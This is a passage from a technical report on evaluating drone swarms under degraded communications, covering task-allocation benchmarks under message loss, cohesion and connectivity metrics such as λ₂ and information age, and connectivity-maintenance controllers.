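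In the replay, the simulated drones crowded around one heavily defended building, but the real swarm had no blockages there because hostile markers disabled drones before they could form a crowd. The simulator had no hostile markers, and the replay left out the commander's improvised orders. Brown and Adams concluded that the simulator was good enough for studying how to reduce congestion, but that predicting a mission's outcome would require simulated enemies.

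To check whether virtual drones are unrealistically reliable, testers can replace one with a real drone and repeat the scenario. If both run the same autonomy software, any consistent difference comes from real flight, radios and sensors. Testers should decide in advance how large a difference would matter, because a few runs can easily miss it. In the earlier hypothetical comparison, which used six pairs of runs with and without links, the estimated difference was accurate to within about 1.6 targets. With the same spread of results, 20 pairs would narrow that to about 0.7. If a difference of one target matters, six pairs are not enough to show that virtual and real drones are interchangeable.

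Testers can use the same approach for sensors by parking a real truck and inserting a simulated one in similar terrain, then comparing how often and from how far away the drones detect each. To test radios, they can switch off the mesh radios on a few live drones while keeping the pilots' control links, then compare the recovery time with that after a simulated outage of the same length. In a set-up like CODE's, they would have to run the radio test without virtual teammates, because the mesh radio also carries the simulation.

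### Mixed tests in 2025 and 2026

On December 11, 2025, the US Navy flew two real BQM-177A target drones in a test off California. NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* (2026) describes a virtual F/A-18 that directed the drones to defend patrol areas against two simulated enemy aircraft. The drones, flown by Shield AI's software, responded when the enemies approached. NAVAIR does not report any loss of communications. This setup would suit a lost-link trial, because testers could delete the virtual leader's orders partway through the mission without touching the real control links. However, the test had only two real aircraft, so testers could learn little from it about how radios behave in a larger team.

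Johns Hopkins APL's *Runtime Safety Assurance for AFWERX Autonomy Prime* describes plans to provide TACE's watchdog and simulated environments to an Air Force program that evaluates new autonomy software quickly and cheaply.

Other work has used the X-62A, an F-16 modified to test flight software. In December 2022, AI agents flew it against simulated opponents, both beyond visual range and in dogfights, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). More recently, students at the Air Force's Test Pilot School flew an AI trained to evade missiles through more than 100 test points. Lockheed Martin reports in *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) that engineers recreated the AI's real flight behavior in simulation and could develop and test updates within hours. The company did not publish figures for how closely the simulation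 matched the real flights.

The X-62A flew alone, so these tests did not involve collaboration. Replaying a team's flight is harder because small timing differences can make the runs diverge. Testers therefore need synchronized clocks on all the drones and a record of when each one sent and received every message.

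## Measuring how well drones divide the work when messages are lost

Once testers can cut links in a controlled way, they need to measure how lost messages affect task allocation, which is how the team decides which drone does which task. When every drone plans for itself, the harm to coordination can be hard to see because each drone's choices look sensible on their own.

### Allocation by auction

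Many decentralized methods work like an auction without an auctioneer. Choi, Brunet and How (2009), in *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, introduced two of them. In the simpler one, the Consensus-Based Auction Algorithm (CBAA), each drone repeats four steps:

1. It works out a bid for every target it knows about. If the bid is the distance to the target, the lowest bid wins.
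2. It claims the target on which its own bid is best, skipping any for which it has already heard a better bid.
3. It records the target, the bid and the winner in a table, and broadcasts the change.
4. When a better bid arrives from a teammate, it updates its table. If it had claimed that target, it drops the claim and bids on another.

Suppose drone A is 4 kilometers from target X and 7 from target Y, while drone B is 6 from X and 9 from Y. Both claim X at first. When B receives A's bid of 4, it gives up X and claims Y. When A receives B's bid of 6, it keeps its claim on X.

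The other method, the Consensus-Based Bundle Algorithm (CBBA), lets each drone claim an ordered list of targets, called a bundle. Choi and colleagues proved that, under reasonable assumptions about how drones score tasks, both methods end with no two drones holding the same task. An asynchronous version, ACBBA, adds timestamps so that drones don't have to synchronize their bids. In *Asynchronous Decentralized Task Allocation for Dynamic Environments*, Johnson, Ponda and colleagues extended it for real-time use. None of these guarantees holds if the network stays split into disconnected groups for a long time.

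### What a lost message does

If A's bid never reaches B, B keeps its claim and both drones fly to X, leaving Y for later. If B's bid is lost instead, nothing changes, because A would have kept X anyway. Two runs with the same number of lost messages can therefore have very different results.

A lost message can also leave a task unassigned. Suppose A claims Y with a bid of 7, then drops it because its battery is low, but B never receives the message saying so. B's table still lists A as the winner, and A's 7 beats the 9 that B would bid, so B doesn't bid. Y stays unvisited until A repeats the message or B's software lets the old claim expire.

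These failures occur in more realistic networks too. *Performance of the asynchronous consensus based bundle algorithm in lossy network environments* (Rantanen, Modares and colleagues, 2018) used a drone network simulator to study how sensitive the algorithm, ACBBA, is to imperfect links. A follow-up, *Decentralized Task Allocation in Lossy Networks* (Rantanen, Mastronarde and colleagues, 2019), found that ACBBA assigned the same task to several agents, which its rules are supposed to prevent.

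### What to measure

Two of the standard measures are distances. MinMax is the longest route flown by any one vehicle, and MinSum is the total distance flown by all. If the drones' routes have lengths L₁ to Lₙ,

MinMax = the largest of L₁, …, Lₙ

MinSum = L₁ + … + Lₙ

MinSum, the total distance flown, and MinMax, the longest distance flown by any one drone, can favor different plans. For example, two drones might start at 0 and 10 on a line, with targets at 3 and 6. If the first drone visits both targets, it flies 6 units and the other stays put, so both measures equal 6. If they take one target each, they fly 3 and 4 units, so MinMax improves to 4 but MinSum worsens to 7. A commander in a hurry would prefer the second plan, and one who needs to save batteries might prefer the first.

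A duplicate visit is a visit to a target that another drone has already dealt with. An unassigned task appears in no drone's plan. Testers can also check the team's whole plan at any moment. Lott and Honary call an allocation viable when every target appears exactly once across the robots' routes, and stable if it then stays the same for a set number of message rounds.

Message load is how much the team transmits to reach its decisions. Lott and Honary divide the number of broadcasts by the total number of steps the robots move. In *Experimental Comparison of Decentralized Task Allocation Algorithms Under Imperfect Communication*, Nayak, Yeotikar and colleagues (2020) count the messages sent by the busiest agent, a more relevant measure if the team wants to avoid detection. Neither measure accounts for message size, so a trial on a crowded channel should also record the number of bytes sent.

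An example shows why one measure is not enough. The drones again start at 0 and 10, with targets at 1, 3, 7 and 9, and each flies one unit of distance per unit of time. With contact, each drone takes the two targets nearest to it and flies 3 units. Without contact, each plans to visit all four targets and flies 9 units.

| | With contact | Without contact, whole flight | Without contact, first 3 units of time |
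|---|---|---|---|
| Time when the team reaches its last target | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| MinMax | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| MinSum | 6 | 18 | 6 |
| Duplicate visits | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The team reaches the last target at time 3 either way, so completion time alone doesn't reveal the failure. The drones also meet head-on at position 5, which is dangerous if they can't receive each other's messages. If a short-range link worked there, each drone would learn that the other had finished its half. Both could then stop after 5 units, for a total of 10 and no duplicate visits.

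The last column of the table shows the result if testers stop counting when the team reaches the last target. Lott and Honary's simulator ends each mission at that point, so it would give this team a perfect score. Real drones without messages can't detect that the mission is over, so testers should keep counting until every drone has stopped work.

Missing a target can even make the distances look better. If each drone in the example wrongly believes the other will visit the target at 7, the second drone visits only the target at 9, and the total distance flown drops from 6 to 4. Distances therefore mean little without the share of tasks the team completed.

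The share of tasks completed is the main measure in Liu and Zhang's rescue simulations, where every task has a deadline. With a radio range of 250 meters, their method completed about 80% of tasks. Completion rates were roughly 20 percentage points lower with older methods, in which the drones settled the whole plan before takeoff. When the drones could keep negotiating in flight, two of those older methods came within about seven points of the new one. Most of the improvement therefore came from negotiating in flight rather than from the new method's other rules. The new method also required more messages and some redundant flying, which the completion rate does not measure.

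### The 2026 benchmark

Lott and Honary's September 2026 benchmark compares six methods in far more detail than earlier studies did. Four simulated robots had to visit ten known targets on a 19-by-19 grid. The researchers used a paired design, testing every method on the same 500 target layouts under each of 25 link conditions. One condition had perfect links, and the other 24 had independent loss, burst loss or fading, each at eight levels.

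Three of the methods had separate settings for MinMax and MinSum, so the benchmark took 112,500 runs. The table gives averages over the 24 conditions with impaired links.

| Method | How each robot chooses | MinMax (steps) | MinSum (steps) | Broadcasts per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBAA | Bids on one target at a time | 26.02 | 96.42 | 5.19 |
| ACBBA | Bids on a bundle, and drops a lost target along with all later ones | 26.91 | 95.73 | 3.71 |
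| PI (Performance Impact) | Compares how much each target adds to a route, and drops only the lost target | 29.05 | 105.92 | 2.48 |
| HIPC (Hybrid Information and Plan Consensus) | Predicts its teammates' plans, then exchanges plans to fix conflicts | 25.12 | 66.95 | 2.61 |
| DMCHBA (Distributed Matching-by-Clone Hungarian-Based Algorithm) | Calculates the whole team's assignment and follows its own part | 24.78 | 89.99 | 2.08 |
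| DGA (Decentralized Genetic Algorithm) | Keeps many complete team plans, improves them by trial and error, and shares good routes | 24.49 | 67.22 | 3.38 |

DGA had the lowest MinMax in 18 of the 24 conditions, but its average lead over DMCHBA was only 0.29 steps, or about 1%. The methods differed much more in total travel. PI's robots traveled 58% farther in total than HIPC's, although PI's longest route was only 16% longer.

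Lost messages also increased total travel more than they lengthened the longest route. With DGA, the longest route was 12% longer on average than with perfect links, while total travel was 25% higher. With PI, total travel rose by 69%. As in the line example, a trial that measured only how quickly the team finished would have missed much of the extra travel. The true increase may be larger, because these totals leave out any travel after the team reached its last target.

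A method with shorter routes can still make more duplicate visits. With the MinMax settings, DMCHBA's longest route was shorter than HIPC's, but DMCHBA averaged 1.71 duplicate visits per mission, while HIPC and DGA each averaged about 1.35.

Percentage changes can make a poorly performing method look robust. PI's longest route grew relatively little as links worsened, but PI had started from a worse score than the other five methods, and its longest route exceeded theirs in every condition. A trial report should give each method's actual scores alongside the percentage change.

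### Settling a plan before moving

In a separate experiment, Lott and Honary kept the robots still and tested whether they could agree on a complete plan. Every robot started with the positions of all ten targets and all four robots. The robots then exchanged messages for up to 500 rounds. A viable plan counted as stable only if it was identical at three checks in a row and stayed unchanged for ten more rounds. The researchers left out CBAA because its robots hold only one target at a time.

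| Method | Perfect links: viable / stable plans, out of 100 | 50% message loss: viable / stable plans, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| ACBBA | 100 / 98 | 35 / 9 |
| PI | 97 / 70 | 18 / 3 |
| HIPC | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| DMCHBA | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| DGA | 100 / 100 | 5 / 4 |

With ACBBA and PI, the robots often reached a good plan and then lost it when later messages made them swap targets again. A tester who checked only once might have seen a viable plan from ACBBA and recorded a success. Some changes in flight are legitimate, such as when a new target appears or a drone goes down. Testers can count the tasks that are reassigned without such a reason.

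DMCHBA's perfect score is little evidence of how well it tolerates lost messages. Each robot uses the Hungarian method, a standard procedure for finding the best way to match workers to jobs, with copies of each robot so that one robot can receive several targets. The calculation always gives the same answer from the same information. Since all four robots started with the same full information, they reached the same plan without sending any allocation messages, and DMCHBA would have scored 100 out of 100 even with no links.

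Once the drones move, their information can differ. Suppose drone A is at 0 on a line, drone B is at 10 and a target is at 4.8. A is closer, so A should go. But the last position report A received from B put B at 9, so A calculates that B is 4.2 units from the target and leaves it to B. B uses its actual distance of 5.2 units and leaves the target to A, so neither drone goes. To test a method like DMCHBA properly, testers should give the drones different information, perhaps by hiding a target from one of them or shifting a teammate's reported position.

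HIPC does send allocation messages, but it probably benefited from the same complete starting information, which lets robots predict one another's plans accurately and leaves them fewer conflicts to fix. Its plans were stable but not always good. With perfect links, HIPC's typical longest route in this experiment was 40 steps, compared with 21 for DGA and 22.5 for DMCHBA.

DGA did best on route length in flight but almost never settled a plan at 50% loss in the other experiment, because robots there had to agree in advance. Its search is partly random, so robots that start with the same information can still arrive at different plans. To agree, they send one another complete plans in pieces, and a receiver can't adopt a plan until it has every piece. If a plan took five pieces and each had a 50% chance of arriving, all five would arrive only about 3% of the time. At 25 and 50 targets, DGA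 produced no viable plan even at 25% loss, probably because longer plans need more pieces.

In flight, DGA's robots don't need to agree on everything. Each robot follows the best plan it has, shares only the routes that change, and replans when it learns that teammates have reached targets. A lost message might cause a duplicate visit, but the mission continues. DGA therefore looks like a poor choice for a team that must settle its plan before entering a jammed area, and a better one for a team that can keep adjusting its plan.

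DGA's computing time could also mislead testers. At 50% message loss, its median planning time fell from 1.35 seconds to 0.70 seconds, but nearly all the attempts failed to produce a usable plan.

### What the benchmark leaves out

The four robots were identical and moved on a grid without obstacles. They knew every target from the start, and no new ones appeared. A lost message could cause a duplicate visit but could not make the team forget a target, so the in-flight results provide little evidence about missed tasks.

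The simulator also never dropped the messages that robots used to avoid collisions. Before each move, a robot announced the square it meant to enter, and the others received the announcement after a short delay. The allocation software could not use these messages. Real drones might send collision and auction messages over the same radio, in which case jamming that disrupts the auction would also make them fly farther apart or accept a higher risk of collision.

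None of the 25 conditions cut the links completely, and calculation took no simulated time. Lott and Honary list tests with physical robots and with targets that appear during the mission as future work.

### Earlier comparisons

Nayak and colleagues compared five methods in 2020: CBAA, ACBBA, PI, HIPC and DHBA, a forerunner of DMCHBA that gives each agent one target at a time. They used the same three kinds of loss and tested 50 randomly generated missions in each condition. With known targets and good links, the longest route travelled by any agent was generally shortest under ACBBA. When agents had to search for the targets first and links were poor, CBAA was generally the better choice because it sent fewer messages, although HIPC sometimes gave shorter routes. A ranking based on known targets may therefore not apply to a search mission.

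The study also tested a case where no messages got through. Distances and message counts were so high for every method that the researchers left this case out of their graphs to keep the other results readable. The next-worst condition still delivered about 4.6% of messages. Agents ran their allocation software ten times a second, so a message from one agent would reach another about every two seconds on average. In that time, an agent would travel 13 units on a map 100 units wide. Even a very poor link can be far better than none if drones resend messages often enough, so testers can't estimate performance under full denial by extrapolating from partial loss.

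*Development of Decentralized Task Allocation Algorithms for Multi-Agent Systems*, a University of Maryland thesis, focuses on links that deliver well under 1% of messages. It argues that existing methods perform poorly on such links and presents two "playbook" methods. Agents with a playbook divide the tasks by rules they share before the mission, much as DMCHBA's robots divide them by a shared calculation. *Distributed Task Allocation Algorithms for Multi-Agent Systems With Very Low Communication* (Bapat, Bora and colleagues, 2022) covers the same problem.

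Cao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Distributed Task Allocation Algorithms Considering Non-Ideal Communication Factors*, added delay and bit errors, which change the contents of a message, and found that bit errors cause conflicting allocations. Suppose the lower bid wins a target, and drone A bids 12 while drone B bids 8. In binary, 12 is 1100, and flipping the first digit gives 0100, which is 4. If B receives A's bid as 4, B drops the target. A receives B's bid correctly as 8 and also drops the target, so neither drone takes it. Many radios detect such errors and discard the message, which turns a bit error into an ordinary loss. Testers should check that their radios do this.

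In Cao and colleagues' comparison, CBBA was the most reliable and efficient method for planning in advance. It also produced the best solutions when planning during the mission, but DHBA was more reliable and communicated less in harsh conditions.

These studies disagree about which method is best. ACBBA did well on route length in 2020 but came fifth of six in Lott and Honary's benchmark. The benchmark's new methods explain only part of ACBBA's lower ranking, because it also fell behind HIPC and CBAA, which Nayak and colleagues had tested too. Differences in implementation, target placement and settings probably matter as well. A planner can use the studies to choose candidate methods, but should compare those methods again on the actual mission.

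### Settings that suit good links may not suit bad ones

One important setting is the bundle length, the number of future targets a robot can hold at once. Nayak and colleagues chose theirs with perfect links and kept it when links got worse. In *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications*, Lott and Honary (2026) tested whether this matters by running ACBBA, PI and HIPC on 300 layouts with six bundle lengths from 1 to 12, once with perfect links and once with 25% independent message loss.

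With perfect links, raising the length of each robot's task list from 1 to 12 cut total travel by 19% for ACBBA, 23% for PI and 32% for HIPC, because a robot with a long list can plan an efficient tour. But longer lists also put more of the work on fewer robots, so the longest route grew by 46%, 94% and 68%, respectively.

At 25% message loss, the best list length for minimizing total travel fell from 12 to 2 for ACBBA and PI. Longer lists probably leave more outdated claims in place when messages go missing. With a length of 12, ACBBA's total travel was 14% higher and its longest route 30% longer than with a length of 2. For PI, the increases were 7% and 42%. HIPC still did best with long lists, perhaps because its robots work out part of the division themselves. The researchers chose the best lengths on some layouts and measured the increases on others, so the result does not come from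 picking settings that happened to suit the test layouts. However, they tested only one level of loss in the main experiment and did not test bursts of lost messages.

A trial report should therefore state the bundle length and the link conditions under which the developers chose it. If the software keeps its good-link settings when jamming starts, the trial should keep them too, because the drones will use them in a real mission. If the aim is to compare the methods at their best, each method needs settings chosen for bad links.

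### Tests on hardware and in flight

Lott and Honary (2026), in *Embedded Evaluation of Task Admission Coalescing in Decentralized Multi-Robot Systems*, ran four of the methods on real processors. They used the Jetson AGX Orin, a powerful computer for robots, and the RP2040, a small and much slower chip. The robots were simulated, and the simulator held each one still for as long as the real processor took to calculate. Each mission had 50 targets, 42 of which appeared after the start, and no messages were lost.

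With the Orin's calculation times included, 60 of 3,000 missions failed to finish, 59 of them because ACBBA stopped making progress. When the researchers set the calculation time to zero, all 3,000 finished. A simulation that ignores calculation time can therefore miss coordination failures, even when communication is perfect.

The slower chip also changed which policy worked best. To make the robots replan less often, the researchers tried withholding new targets until four had accumulated. In four matched missions with HIPC, this cut the average time from a target's appearance to its first visit by 39% on the RP2040 but increased it by 28% on the Orin. Testers should therefore run the allocation software on the drone's own processor, or at least slow the simulation to match it.

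In *C2-Explorer*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) flew three real drones through woodland and a building with pillars. The drones mapped the space and divided the unexplored parts among themselves. Whenever drones are within radio range of each other, the one with the lowest ID number temporarily becomes the host, calculates the division and sends each drone its share. If the team splits, each group can have its own host, but the hosts may assign the same area twice. Yan and colleagues present the flights as evidence that the system is feasible. Their main performance result comes from simulation, where the system cut exploration time by an average of 43% compared with other methods.

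Larger field trials used real vehicles to test CODE's attacks during simulated jamming and Heron Systems' auction among OFFSET's robots, but their published results don't include measurements of duplicate visits or unassigned tasks at known levels of message loss.

### What a flight log must record

Testers can calculate all these measures afterward if each drone stores the right data on board and testers keep a master list of tasks.

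| Measure | Data needed |
|---|---|
| MinMax and MinSum | Each drone's true position over time, until it stops working |
| Duplicate visits | The drone, target and time of every visit, and how many visits each task required |
| Unassigned tasks | Each drone's full task list whenever it changes, and the time when each task appeared |
| Stability | The same task lists, with the event that caused each change |
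| Message load | The sender, type, size and time of every message |
| Message loss | An identification number for every message sent, and the numbers each drone received |

Testers need each drone's true position from a source that the simulated jamming doesn't affect. If a drone's navigation has drifted, its own record may show a visit to a target that it missed by 80 meters. To explain why a drone chose a task, testers also need its own position estimate and its stored information about its teammates.

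Drones may give the same target different names, so testers should match every target to the master list before counting. Otherwise, two drones that visit one truck can appear to have visited two different trucks. The log should also include the number of visits each target requires, because some missions need a second drone to confirm what the first one found. Without that number, testers would count the confirming visit as wasted effort.

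Each drone should also log its software version, its bundle length and how long each calculation took. For every bid or claim, the logs should record when the drone made it, when each teammate received it and when that teammate's software acted on it. Testers can use these times to tell a software problem, where a drone received a bid and ignored it, from a link problem, where the bid never arrived.

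Small clock errors can hide a failure. Suppose drone A drops a task at 10.0 seconds and drone B claims it at 10.4, so nobody holds it for 0.4 seconds. If B's clock is 0.5 seconds behind, the combined log shows B claiming the task at 9.9 seconds, so the gap disappears and both drones appear to hold the task for 0.1 seconds.

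## Measuring whether the group stays together and connected

Testers need to measure physical cohesion (where the drones are and how they move) separately from network connectivity (which drones can reach each other), because drones can fly close together without being able to exchange messages, or exchange messages while spread over many kilometers. For example, a building can block the link between two drones only 50 meters apart. *A Minimalistic 3D Self-Organized UAV Flocking Approach for Desert Exploration* (2024) describes nine quadcopters that flocked over dunes in Abu Dhabi. They exchanged positions over Wi-Fi in ten runs and located one another with ultraviolet lights and cameras in another ten. A flock that uses cameras could stay together even if it lost every radio link.

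### Measures of cohesion

Dispersion measures how far the drones are from the group's center. Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues (2025), in *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms*, define it as

dispersion = √[(1/N) × Σ |rᵢ − r_c|²]

where rᵢ is the position of drone i and r_c is the average position of all N drones.

Suppose nine drones fly together and a tenth has strayed 1,000 meters away. The center is 100 meters from the nine and 900 meters from the straggler, so the dispersion is 300 meters. Ten drones spaced evenly around a circle with a radius of 300 meters have the same dispersion, although none of them has strayed. The distance from each drone to its nearest neighbor separates the two cases:

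nearest-neighbor distance of drone i = the smallest |rᵢ − rⱼ| over all other drones j

The largest nearest-neighbor distance is about 1,000 meters for the team with the straggler and 185 meters for the circle. The smallest indicates the risk of collision. A trial report needs dispersion as well as nearest-neighbor distances, because if a team splits into two tight groups of five, 2 kilometers apart, every nearest-neighbor distance looks normal and only the dispersion, about 1,000 meters, shows the split.

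Polarization measures whether the drones are heading the same way:

polarization = (1/N) × |Σ vᵢ/|vᵢ||

where vᵢ is the velocity of drone i. It equals 1 when all the drones fly in the same direction. Random headings do not average out to zero in a small team. Verdoucq and colleagues put the chance level at about ½√(π/N), which is 0.28 for ten drones, so a score of 0.3 from ten drones is almost no evidence of coordination.

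In *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments*, Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues (2018) scored alignment by comparing headings only between drones in the same cluster, a group joined by short distances. If a flock splits into two halves that fly in opposite directions, this score can be a perfect 1 while polarization falls to 0. They therefore also counted isolated drones and required the smallest cluster to contain more than a fifth of the flock. A flock of 30 split into two groups of 15 would still pass, because they considered well-aligned subgroups a reasonably good result over a large area.

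Low alignment is not always a fault. In *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones* (2023), Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues flew 100 drones inside a circle with a radius of 125 meters. Each drone had its own destination, so they had no reason to share a heading. Balázs and colleagues call this traffic, as distinct from flocking.

Testers also have to decide which parts of a flight to score. *Flocking behavior for dynamic and complex swarm structures* (2026) reports only steady flight and leaves out takeoff, landing and the move into position. That makes sense for comparing flocking rules, but the 50-aircraft flight at Camp Roberts came closest to splitting during launch, so a trial should include those phases and score them separately.

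### Measures of connectivity

To measure connectivity, testers map the working links at each moment. The simplest measures are the share of drones in the largest connected group and the share of the run during which the team is split. The length of the longest split also matters, since a ten-minute run that is split 10% of the time could contain sixty one-second splits or one lasting a minute.

These measures don't reveal how close a connected team is to splitting. Algebraic connectivity, usually written λ₂, does this better. Capelli, Fouad and colleagues (2021), in *Decentralized Connectivity Maintenance with Time Delays using Control Barrier Functions*, define it as the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian matrix L = D − A. In the simplest version, A has a 1 for every linked pair of drones and a 0 elsewhere, and D has each drone's number of links on its diagonal. For four drones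 in a chain,

```
L =   1  -1   0   0
     -1   2  -1   0
      0  -1   2  -1
      0   0  -1   1
```

λ₂ can also be defined without matrices. Each drone gets a number, and the numbers must add up to 0 and their squares to 1. Each link contributes the squared difference between the numbers of the two drones it connects. λ₂ is the smallest total of these contributions that any choice of numbers can produce.

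For the chain, the best numbers are −0.65, −0.27, 0.27 and 0.65. The middle link contributes 0.29 and each end link 0.15, for a total of about 0.59. If the middle link fails, each drone in one pair can take −0.5 and each drone in the other pair 0.5. Each remaining link then joins two equal numbers, so the total is 0.

| Four drones | Links | λ₂ | Largest connected group | Link failures needed to split the team |
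|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 3 | 0.59 | 4 | 1 |
| Star, with one drone linked to the other three | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Ring | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Every pair linked | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Chain without its middle link | 2 | 0 | 2 | Already split |

The numbers also show where a network is weak. *Reliability- and Connectivity-Constrained Age-of-Information Optimization for UAV Swarm IoT Data Collection* (2026) notes that a link between drones with very different numbers crosses a bottleneck, so strengthening that link raises λ₂ a lot.

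A team with a higher λ₂ can be more vulnerable to losing a single drone. Panerati, Ramtoula and colleagues (2019), in *Decentralized Connectivity Control in Quadcopters*, warn that a connected network can still depend heavily on a few vulnerable members. The star scores higher than the chain, but if its central drone crashes, the other three are cut off from one another. If the chain loses one of its middle drones, two of the remaining three stay linked. Testers can measure this vulnerability by deleting each drone from the map in turn and finding the largest group that stays connected.

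A λ₂ of zero also doesn't indicate how severe a split is. In a 30-drone team, λ₂ is zero whether one drone has lost contact or the team has split in half, but the largest connected group contains 97% of the drones in the first case and 50% in the second.

λ₂ scores from different trials are hard to compare. When every pair of drones is linked, λ₂ equals the number of drones, but for a chain of 12 it is only 0.07. Many researchers also give longer links less weight. With the weighting that Capelli and colleagues suggest, a four-drone chain scores 0.28 instead of 0.59 if neighboring drones are half the maximum radio range apart. The usual calculation also assumes that links work in both directions, but a jammed drone may be able to send but not receive. Testers should record each direction separately and count a link only when both work.

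### Why a snapshot misleads

Suppose the links in the four-drone chain alternate. Drones 1 and 2 can exchange messages in odd-numbered seconds, as can drones 3 and 4. In even-numbered seconds, only drones 2 and 3 can. λ₂ is zero in every snapshot, so a tester would report that the team was split for the whole run. But drone 1's position reaches drone 2 in second 1, drone 3 in second 2 and drone 4 in second 3, and a fresh position follows every two seconds. After the first position arrives, drone 4's information about drone 1 is never more than about four seconds old.

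Averaging the links over the run can instead make the group look more connected than it was. Each link in this example works half the time, so the average network is a connected chain with a λ₂ of 0.29. The average would be the same if the middle link worked only in the first half of the run and the two end links only in the second half, but then nothing drone 1 sent would ever reach drone 3 or 4. *Reliability- and Connectivity-Constrained Age-of-Information Optimization* calculates λ₂ from average links, but it also requires each link to meet a minimum reliability, so that the real network stays close to the average one.

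A better measure is the age of each drone's information:

age of drone i's information about drone j = current time − time when j recorded the newest information that i holds

Testers can then report the share of pairs whose information stays below an age limit throughout each time window. This measure includes relayed messages and reflects the order in which links appear.

Vásárhelyi and colleagues collected similar data during five minutes of a flight with 32 drones. Five times a second, each drone logged how long ago it had last received a message from each of the others, producing about 1.35 million records. Reception was nearly perfect within 20 meters, and long outages began to appear beyond 50 meters. The log covered only direct messages, so it would not show information relayed through a third drone.

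In Panerati and colleagues' field test, a relayed message sometimes took a longer path and arrived after a newer one. A log of arrival times would make that old information look recent, so each message should carry the time when its original sender created it.

### Keeping a team connected, and what it costs

Some teams use a controller that changes the drones' flight commands to stop the network from splitting. According to *A Complete Set of Connectivity-aware Local Topology Manipulation Operations for Robot Swarms* (2022), the strictest type preserves every link that existed at the start. Others let links come and go as long as the network as a whole stays connected. Capelli and colleagues' controller takes the command that the mission calls for and makes the smallest change that satisfies

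rate of change of λ₂ ≥ −(λ₂ − ε)

where ε is a chosen threshold. When λ₂ is far above ε, the robots can spread out quickly. When it reaches ε, it may not fall any further.

This worked in an ideal simulation, but when the researchers tried it on three small ground robots, λ₂ dipped below the threshold. Simulations with a delay of a tenth of a second reproduced the problem, because each robot was calculating λ₂ from its teammates' old positions. The researchers' remedy was to assume the worst about every distance:

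assumed distance = measured distance + 2 × top speed × (delay + safety allowance)

For drones flying at 20 meters a second with a one-second delay, this adds at least 40 meters. With a radio range of 250 meters, a drone could then move no more than 210 meters from a teammate, which shrinks the area it can use around that teammate by 29%.

Jamming exposes a more basic weakness, because the controller needs messages to work out whether messages can get through. Capelli and colleagues' robots also treat two robots as linked whenever they are within a set distance. If a jammer silenced a closely spaced team, the controller could still calculate a λ₂ that indicates a connected team from the last known positions. *Failure-Tolerant Connectivity Maintenance for Robot Swarms* (2019) raises a related objection, that λ₂ takes so long to compute that the estimate becomes brittle in noisy conditions.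 Testers should therefore compare the λ₂ each drone calculated with the value calculated afterward from the messages that arrived.

Panerati and colleagues tested whether a controller of this kind would receive the data it needs outdoors. Pilots flew three quadcopters over a field in Lanzarote, up to hundreds of meters apart, while the drones exchanged the controller's messages. In 24% to 31% of the program's cycles, a drone lacked the position message it needed from a given neighbor, and in 5% to 9% it lacked the messages from both neighbors. The controller did not steer the drones, so the test doesn't show whether it would have kept them together. *Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports a controller that kept five real drones connected, but they flew indoors, and a central computer steered them using a motion-capture system that measured their positions 240 times a second.

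Garcia Cegarra, Vanneaux and colleagues (2026) point out in *Connectivity-Aware Graph Extension for Decentralized Multi-Robot Exploration* that constant connectivity limits how far a swarm can expand, so the main drawback is a smaller search area. Staying connected can also leave some drones unavailable for searching. In an indoor flight described in *Multi-UAV Deployment in Obstacle-Cluttered Environments with LOS Connectivity* (2025), four of the six drones served as connectors so that the other two could reach their targets.

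A trial can measure how much the controller hinders the mission by repeating each scenario with the controller off and with several values of ε. Some targets must be far enough away that reaching them would strain the network, or the controller will never intervene and will appear not to hinder the mission at all. Capelli and colleagues tested an extreme case by commanding the robots to run away from one another.

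The controller can look harmful if testers score the area searched but useful if they score the area reported to the base in time. For example, a team might search 100 square kilometers with the controller off but deliver findings from only 60 in time. With the controller on, it might search 75 and deliver findings from 72.

Testers should also give the drones an order that would break the network. *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes six simulated drones whose controller can always override the human operator's input to prevent a disconnection. That may be right for an inspection, but a commander who wants to send one drone beyond radio range needs to know that the controller will prevent it.

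Some teams plan for occasional contact instead. In *Communication-Constrained Multi-Robot Exploration With Adaptive Communication Windows* (2026), robots weigh the drawbacks of reconnecting against the value of exploring further. *Fast and scalable multi-robot deployment planning under connectivity constraints* (2025) associates intermittent communication with non-critical missions, where teams can accept disconnections to move more freely.

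### Outdoor flights

Outdoor evidence is scarce. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, surveyed 330 recent papers on multi-robot and swarm systems. Only 8% included any outdoor experiment, and only 1% used more than three drones.

In *Outdoor flocking and formation flight with autonomous aerial robots* (2014), Vásárhelyi and colleagues described flying ten drones as a flock, but that system did not scale beyond 4 meters a second. In 2018, they reported flights of 10 to 15 minutes with 30 quadcopters at the same altitude, at 4, 6 and 8 meters a second. Each drone calculated its own movements. The average distance to the nearest neighbor varied between 12 and 30 meters, the closest pair stayed about 5 to 15 meters apart, and no drones collided.

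The drones typically received only 40% to 80% of the messages sent by nearby teammates. Because each drone sent 11 messages a second over two radios, a neighbor received about four to nine a second. The drones also estimated where their neighbors had moved between messages. The flights are good evidence that a flock can tolerate frequent, short gaps. They are weaker evidence that a flock can stay together, because virtual walls around an area 200 to 260 meters wide kept the drones from dispersing. The software had no long-range attraction between drones, so it would not have pulled a straggler back over open country.

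In April 2025, Verdoucq and colleagues flew ten quadcopters using flocking rules that did include attraction. The drones flew in a circular area 50 meters across, in gusts of up to 33 kilometers an hour, while the researchers varied how strongly each drone matched the headings of two neighbors. With weak matching, the drones stayed fairly close together but pointed in different directions, which shows why cohesion needs more than one measure. When another drone flew at the group, the flock split into upper and lower parts, then rejoined about five seconds after the intruder had left. A ground station relayed all the positions and commands, so the flights tested the flocking rules in real wind but not the loss of links between drones.

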